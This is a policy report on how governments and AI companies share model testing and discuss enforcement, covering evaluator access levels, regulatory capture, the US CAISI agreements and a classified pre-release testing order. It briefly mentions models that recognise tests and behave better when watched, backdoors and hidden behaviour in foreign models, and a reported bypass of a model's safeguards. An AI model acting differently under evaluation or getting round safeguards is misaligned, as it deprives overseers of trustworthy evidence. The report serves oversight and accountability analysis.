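# How governments and AI companies share testing and talk about enforcement

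## Why oversight of general-purpose AI depends on cooperation with its makers

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, producing images and video, answering questions about law or chemistry, and operating a computer for its user. A company builds it by training a model, which means running huge amounts of data through specialised chips until the model can reproduce the patterns in the data. Other companies may then build the model into their own products. Governments worry particularly about the most capable models, known as frontier models, because these might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such dangerous abilities, so *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as those that could have them,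 and somebody has to check whether they do.

Governments mostly cannot check general-purpose AI systems alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes specialised staff. Few organisations outside industry have both the money and the staff. Companies make over 90% of notable AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The most capable models are also the least transparent, because their makers increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the datasets. Frontier companies have stopped reporting how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their models contain, according to the report's *Research and Development* summary, but outsiders can still estimate the computing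 power used in training.

Anyone can question a model once it is on sale, but by then any harm may have begun, and a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Some companies publish a model's weights, the full set of its parameters. Outsiders can then study the model as closely as they like, but the maker cannot recall it.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to judge, because they generate none of the user complaints, researchers' findings and press reports that a product on the market does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the problem as circular: regulators need information to oversee these systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They compared European and American rules, enacted or proposed, as of January 2026. California and New York required confidential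 summaries of risk from internal use, but not the test data behind them, and neither state had an independent way to verify the summaries. A federal bill would have let officials request a model's code, data and weights, but only if they already knew which company to ask. Nuclear regulators have inspectors on site and drug regulators receive trial plans in advance, so both start from a better position. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists disclosures meant to narrow the information gap, some for the public and some for regulators only.

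Legal powers would help regulators but would not end their dependence on AI companies. Even an agency with the right to see everything would need the company's engineers to set up access and explain what the agency was seeing.

### Testing together and talking about rules

Cooperation between governments and AI companies comes in two main forms. One is shared testing infrastructure, meaning test sets, software, simulated networks, secure facilities or computers that both sides supply or use. For example, a government laboratory might build a simulated office network while a company supplies an unreleased model and the chips to run it, so that the two teams can test together whether the model can break in.

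The other form is regulatory dialogue, in which a company and an oversight body regularly discuss what the rules require and how the body will enforce them. For instance, a company might show officials a draft safety report a month before a release and learn which omissions would lead to a formal demand or a fine.

Testing gives governments evidence about a model, and dialogue settles what the company must do about that evidence. The two affect each other. Officials who will soon need a company's next model for testing have a reason to be lenient when they meet with the company about the rules.

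### What a model test involves

To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers write tasks that an attacker would have to carry out. They run the model on each task many times, because its answers vary, and give it tools and better instructions to see how much it can do when someone is trying hard. They most fear a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability, but they can also overrate a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more access to the model reduces both kinds of error, and they sort that access into levels.

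With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does through a public interface. But a company trains its commercial model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters around it. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns little about whether it could. Testers therefore ask the company to switch off the filters and provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether a poor answer reflects a refusal or a lack of ability.

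Grey-box access gives testers part of the model's inner workings. They might see the probability of each possible next word, which lets them estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without sampling thousands of answers. They might also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access adds the rest: the model's internal states while it runs, and the signals that developers use to adjust it during training. With these, testers can tamper with the model directly and sometimes find behaviour that no question would have revealed.

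Researchers label the types of access somewhat differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, training data and internal documents. There is less disagreement that outside testers often get black-box access and little else, and that the developer decides what access to give them.

Testers also need information about the model that they cannot get by using it, such as the results of the company's own tests. OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation is useful, but the tester has to trust the company that it is true.

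Too little time restricts a test as much as too little access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they follow EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. In a week, testers can run their existing tests and try the obvious tricks, but they usually cannot design new tests for the model or fix and repeat the ones that failed. A longer period delays the release, and the company may keep changing the model during testing, so the results may be for a version that nobody will use.

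Companies have sound reasons to hold some things back. Researchers have shown that a model's word probabilities can be enough to work out parts of its design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model for an attack, and an honest one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. The usual safeguard is to keep the model on the company's servers and give testers temporary accounts on a controlled interface that logs everything they do. For the most sensitive material, testers can pass background checks and work under escort in a secure room, as auditors in other industries do. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risk, and they may well be right about leaks. But if the room belongs to the company, the company also decides who comes in and can watch what they look at.

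Even good access does not guarantee a sound result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a model that does so may behave better in the test.

### Regulatory capture

This cooperation puts officials and company staff in close contact for long periods, with the officials usually asking for something. The standard worry about such closeness is regulatory capture, the lasting diversion of oversight from the public interest towards the interests of the overseen industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for diversion that happens consistently or repeatedly and that the industry brought about on purpose.

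Capture can work through three channels, all of which appear in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a study of American bank regulation. In the material channel, an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding, or an official may hope for a better-paid job at one of them.

If an agency knows only what a firm tells it and cannot check it, the agency will tend to reach the firm's conclusions, even when every official acts in good faith. A firm can get a similar effect by overwhelming the agency with complicated submissions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI partly on the grounds that officials find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do.

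Through the cultural channel, officials come to share the industry's outlook, which may happen because they identify with people in the industry, admire them or know them socially. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. One of the institution's executives introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor, and the person replied, "No, I'm one of you." That person worked for the institution's regular government regulator, which kept a team in the building. The story is weak evidence, and Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that this kind of influence is very hard to prove because regulatory decisions always have several causes.

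Lobbying is ordinary influence when a company argues openly that a proposed test is badly designed, and the agency examines the argument and could reject it. If the agency agrees because the test really is bad, the agreement is honest, and the company's gain is not evidence of improper influence. Carpenter and Moss stress that an industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, by mistake, or because the rule also serves the public. The influence is no longer ordinary if the agency always gives way on points it cannot check, after the company has worked to keep it unable to check them.

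Cooperation and regulatory capture can look alike from outside. *Frontier AI Regulation*, written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, discussed the option of licensing frontier models, which might keep smaller rivals out of the market. It also called for outside scrutiny of models like those these companies made, and for government power to enforce safety standards. The writers' affiliations are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they do not show that it was self-serving. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that fast innovation, unequal access to information and the concentration of resources in a few firms make capture more likely in AI.

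### The enforcement pyramid

An agency will know too little about AI companies if it keeps them at a distance, but working closely with them may make it too lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, described the same dilemma in older industries. Part of their answer was the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator uses harsher measures only when milder ones fail. In their example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, the agency starts with persuasion, which settles most cases. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then moves to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally permanent loss of the firm's licence. When the firm complies, the agency is supposed to forgive it and return to milder measures.

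A regulator whose only penalty is drastic has less power than it seems to. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of the power to take a television station off the air. The public would accept this only for the most extraordinary offence, and the station's owners know it, so the threat has little effect in everyday disputes. Firms can also gain by stalling, because negotiating delays the cost of complying and may win them concessions. Penalties that rise with delay remove this advantage.

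The most severe sanctions, at the top of the enforcement pyramid, have an effect even if the agency never uses them, because firms settle early when they know how much worse the penalties could get. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that if legislators "lop the tops off" these pyramids, persuasion and self-regulation become less likely to work. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

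The argument also applies to information, which AI regulators lack most. Braithwaite saw safety managers at coal mines take a government inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix. An inspector who acts like a police officer hears about fewer such hazards. But people confide in a friendly inspector partly because they fear punishment and expect to escape it by helping, and they have no such reason to confide in an agency that never punishes anyone. A body that tests AI models without legal powers has only persuasion, the base of the pyramid, unless bad publicity or another part of government can supply the penalties above it.

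### Four questions for any arrangement

Control over access is the first thing to check in any arrangement between a government and an AI company. If the company decides which version of the model the government tests, how much access testers get and how many days they have, it can shape the findings before anyone runs a test.

The material channel works because an agency that relies on the company to pay for its staff, computers or building has something to lose by displeasing it.

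When testers can publish their results without the company's approval, other experts can check both the company's claims and the agency's judgement. Some findings have to stay secret because they would help an attacker, so it matters who decides what to withhold.

If a company faces no consequences for refusing to take part in testing or for stopping halfway, the agency has to stay on good terms with it to keep testing.

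## The US testing centre and its voluntary agreements with five AI companies

The US government announced its first formal testing agreements with AI companies in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body that the Biden administration had set up after a 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The memoranda were to give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also covered joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now the AI Security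 Institute (AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Memoranda of this kind are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking any law.

In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and would look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign AI systems. It would be the industry's main government contact for testing, help companies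 develop voluntary standards, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

CAISI therefore has to both judge the risks of American models and defend their makers against foreign rules. An official who has just told a European government that its rules are too strict would find it hard to announce that an American model is dangerous.

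Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The centre's daily work seems to have changed less than the language did. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI kept testing models, although many people had expected it to turn to speeding up AI, and it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

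On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. By then it had renegotiated the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The Commerce Department did not disclose the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot compare the new memoranda with the old ones.

### What the companies agreed to

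The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing after release is useful because companies keep changing their products, and some flaws appear only when a model is connected to the browser, files and accounts a customer would give it.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, such as helpful-only models. Nothing that NIST has announced gives CAISI a right to such a version, so each company can apparently decide, model by model, whether to provide one.

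The agreements also support testing in classified settings. This expands the centre's role, since Lutnick's 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Some of the best test questions are themselves secret, because a precise question about a weapon can reveal what the government knows about it. Testers would not want to send such questions to a company's ordinary servers.

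CAISI can call on the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists from several government agencies, for expertise it lacks. CAISI convenes the group, whose members regularly give feedback on evaluations, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. CAISI's staff know machine learning and computer security, but much of the government's knowledge about pathogens, nuclear material and foreign hackers is held by the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Including more evaluators may also protect against regulatory capture. If a few CAISI officials grew too close to a company, specialists from other agencies could still look at the same results and disagree.

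The rest is research and information exchange. NIST said that it had drafted the agreements flexibly so that both sides could respond quickly as AI advances. It said little about what should happen when a test goes badly, beyond mentioning "voluntary product improvements". The company decides whether to fix the problem and whether to release the model in the meantime.

### What the tests turned up

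By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first memoranda, a lot for such a small organisation. But NIST did not break the total down by company or risk, and the count does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any of them changed a company's plans.

The public knows most about some security work done in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early consultations grew into a continuing arrangement that gave US and UK government testers access to the company's systems at several stages of development. Testers who see a model only in its final week can do little more than report problems, so earlier access is useful because the company still has time to change the design.

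In July 2025 CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had access before the launch, which helped it learn how the system worked, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that a skilled attacker could have exploited in some circumstances. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

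CAISI's testers at first concluded that the flaws were useless to an attacker, and changed their minds only after further analysis. If they had been able to test only for a few days before a launch, they might have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaborations can go deeper than one-off tests before a release. OpenAI's parallel work with AISI on biological misuse ran for months, with roughly weekly meetings, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

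NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that the centre's work led the companies to improve their security, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The government and the companies agree that the collaboration worked, but both had reason to want it to look successful.

Security flaws are also the easiest issue for a testing centre and a company to agree on. OpenAI wants its product to be secure, so it benefits when government experts look for flaws for free. It would be harder for CAISI to tell a company that its next model could help someone build a weapon and that the launch should wait. There is no public example of a CAISI finding that delayed a release against a company's wishes.

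### Directors, reports and the White House in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days, and the centre has been short of leadership since. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for any lawful purpose.

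Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department said that his appointment was always temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become the head of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting director and still held the post in early November.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put into effect Executive Order 14409, which creates a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president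 on computer security. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials objected that the executive order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

The order to stop came amid worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Caution is fair because a detailed report on how a model could help attackers may itself be useful to them. That risk would justify cutting passages or withholding particular reports, but it does not obviously justify stopping them all.

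Members of both parties in Congress objected. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. Budd supported the National Security Agency's new role in testing models but asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

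On 13 August, Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify removing two directors, blocking the reports, and taking down documentation about the testing agreements. In May, the Commerce Department had deleted a section of its website on the deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Khanna counted Fall as ousted, but the department said the departure was planned.

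The halt was narrower than some news coverage suggested. NIST's list of the centre's output includes assessments of three Chinese models published after the order: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. The centre has since also published guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a task. The list has no evaluation of an American model from after June 2026.

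It seems to have had few in the year before the order of June 2026 stopped them. The list includes a joint American and British test of a model before its release, but that dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. After the name changed in 2025, it mostly evaluated Chinese models. One likely reason is that several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download a model and study it without asking its maker. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the company's cooperation, and it could lose access to the next one if it publishes an unflattering report.

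By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the name change probably followed from that order.

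That month the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. If both accounts are right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News ran the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

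Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House will politicise decisions about serious matters such as bioweapons, and that someone may alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The second view has some merit, because CAISI had little influence when it was further from the president. When the administration blocked two of Anthropic's models in mid-2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days beforehand, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

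If the White House wanted to strengthen the centre, it would presumably appoint a director, ask for a larger budget and let the centre publish again. By early November 2026 the centre still had no permanent director and had published no report on an American model since the summer. The critics have the stronger case so far, though a few weeks is a short time to judge a reorganisation.

### Industry capture or political control?

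The public evidence on CAISI does not show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires deliberate action by industry. White House officials ordered the halt to publication, and the accounts of it do not name any company that asked for one. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before. It had an interest in doing so, since government testers find flaws in its products at no charge, and a friendly centre without legal powers may suit a company better than a regulator that has them. But a company that wanted to silence CAISI would be unlikely to campaign for it.

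There is much better evidence for control by politicians. The White House removed one director within days, stopped the reports and put its own people in charge of senior staff. It is less clear whether this control extends to the findings themselves, since nobody has identified a test result that an official changed. The closest case is Khanna's citation of reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this and to publish "as appropriate". Leaving out a whole category of results is milder than falsifying them, but it still withholds information that the centre once thought worth publishing.

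AI companies could also get their way without capturing CAISI, by winning over the White House, which now decides what the centre publishes. Transformer names several business leaders among the people who influenced the decision on Anthropic's models, along with a White House official who pressed for terms friendlier to industry. But the administration blocked Anthropic's models even though Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies and has an agreement with CAISI. Any influence companies have in the White House is uneven, and they do not all want the same things.

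A law would protect CAISI most directly, since the centre exists by administrative decision and another decision could abolish it. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre within NIST by statute, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed placing it in another department, such as Energy or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with judging whether a product is safe. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a White House from choosing a compliant director.

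### Access, money, publication and refusal

The companies control access to their unreleased models because CAISI has voluntary agreements with them rather than a legal right to access. CAISI has announced no minimum testing period and no list of what a company must provide. Access has sometimes been good, as with ChatGPT Agent.

No company funds CAISI, so it is less exposed to the most obvious form of capture. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and says that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft bill, the Great American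 AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

CAISI recruits from the companies it tests. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The centre could hardly find this expertise elsewhere, but staff who came from a company may expect to work for one again, and with its budget the centre can do little to outbid an employer like OpenAI.

The White House decides whether CAISI may publish its findings on American models, and has apparently not allowed it to do so since June 2026. The companies may still describe the tests, so they are now the main public source on what the US government finds in their products. They have reported little lately. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing,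 or the companies may have withheld its findings, or the government may have classified them. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge whether the programme still works.

A company breaks no law by refusing a test or ignoring the result, but it may still have reason to fear the government. In mid-2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. In the enforcement pyramid, CAISI offers advice at the base and other officials can impose a drastic penalty at the top, with very little in between. The advice and the penalty are barely connected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models, while CAISI's director held technical meetings. Executives watching this would have learned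 that they needed friends near the president, but not necessarily that they needed to satisfy the testers.

The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier models, and would require every frontier company to have a licensed auditor. The companies could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

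## The classified US framework for testing models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after declining to sign a similar order. He had worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Until then his administration had mostly tried to minimise AI regulation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change largely to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited the model's release in April because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software.

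A bank could use such a model to find and fix security flaws in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. To give the bank a head start, the order sets up a voluntary process in which the government gets access to a powerful model first, then selected organisations, then everyone else.

### From benchmark to trusted partners

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a framework for access. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were to lead the work and had to consult White House officials and the director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

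The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how good a model is at hacking. It is narrower than CAISI's testing because it does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not set the threshold, and the agencies keep it classified.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of Homeland Security's cyber agency and others from the Pentagon as appropriate. The list does not include NIST, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the decision.

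A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often misdescribed this as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to electricity utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, two months before the public.

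Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before the utilities got it would still comply with the order. Even the full period is barely longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives two purposes for early access, "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing partners. Elsewhere it says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access to the best model on the market is worth money, and without criteria nobody can tell whether a partner got it on merit.

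Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from reading "this section" as authority to require a licence, clearance or permit before a company develops or releases a model. But the clause limits only section 3, and a later part of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so an agency that can block a model under some other law can still do so.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

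Section 2 of the order deals with the software flaws that AI models find. If ten companies scan the same popular program with AI, they may report the same flaw ten times, and its maintainers have to sort through the reports. The order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

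The government launched the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to the White House (2026), it was already receiving and ranking flaws, using the government's existing powers and resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. It also warned that federal systems could become a target if they held sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

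A 2015 law gives companies the protection from lawsuits they want when they share information about flaws, but it was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to make the government publish its AI rules. The complaint also notes that the White House named no company taking part.

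Even so, GOLD EAGLE is probably the least contentious part of the order, because almost everyone gains when someone fixes a flaw. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a company may sell its product.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would measure models or report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The next day the White House met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported, but companies that were not invited learned nothing.

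The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. When asked about publishing the framework, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which quotes unnamed people who attended the briefings. They said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would be kept in high-security storage with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, so no single office would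 be in charge.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd on safety grounds, because the maker of an open model cannot recall it once it is released. Nvidia's staff attended the briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The meeting may have been ordinary lobbying, or unrelated to the exclusion. The administration may have thought that a waiting period makes no sense for a model that is already public, but that would not explain why the framework also excludes open models that have not yet been released.

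Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The results then apply to the version customers will get, but the company has little time to fix serious problems and may already have promised the model to partners.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, in a letter that Semafor saw first. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the groups argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies because only they know the rules. Small companies cannot be sure whether the framework covers their models without seeing the definition, even if most of them do not make models powerful enough to qualify. A small company that hopes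 to become a trusted partner also does not know how to apply.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit. Protect Democracy was asking for the framework's text, the terms for joining, the names of participants and the process for granting access, not the classified tests or thresholds. Nothing it asked for would obviously help an attacker.

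### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign.

The accord, which is separate from the testing framework, concerns how companies police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this. According to the text, laws may eventually require these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company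 that ignores it, as *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to convene an independent board committee by then. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and each company picks its own auditor, who may want to be hired again.

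### Pressure behind a voluntary system

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on the market. The Congressional Research Service refers to only one model, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, and cut off all customers to be sure that it did.

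The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published neither the directive nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

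Before Anthropic launched Fable, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping the company test the model's safeguards. Fable was still suddenly recalled.

The government did not publicly state the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never so broadly or for access to an AI model. If this was the basis, the executive order's ban on licensing was irrelevant, because the power came from another law.

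The government first reopened access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to DW. Protect Democracy says that officials called these firms "trusted partners", a term from the executive order, but did not publish their names or the reasons for choosing them. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other promises, to look for security risks and address them. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

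Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to government-vetted partners. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has not yet proved it. If it is true, both companies were restricting access in the way section 3 describes more than a month before the framework was ready.

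Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February after they disagreed over military uses of its models. That label can shut a company out of defence work. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the June directive was also aimed specifically at Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, Anthropic is expected to voluntarily submit its unreleased models to an agency of the department it is fighting in court.

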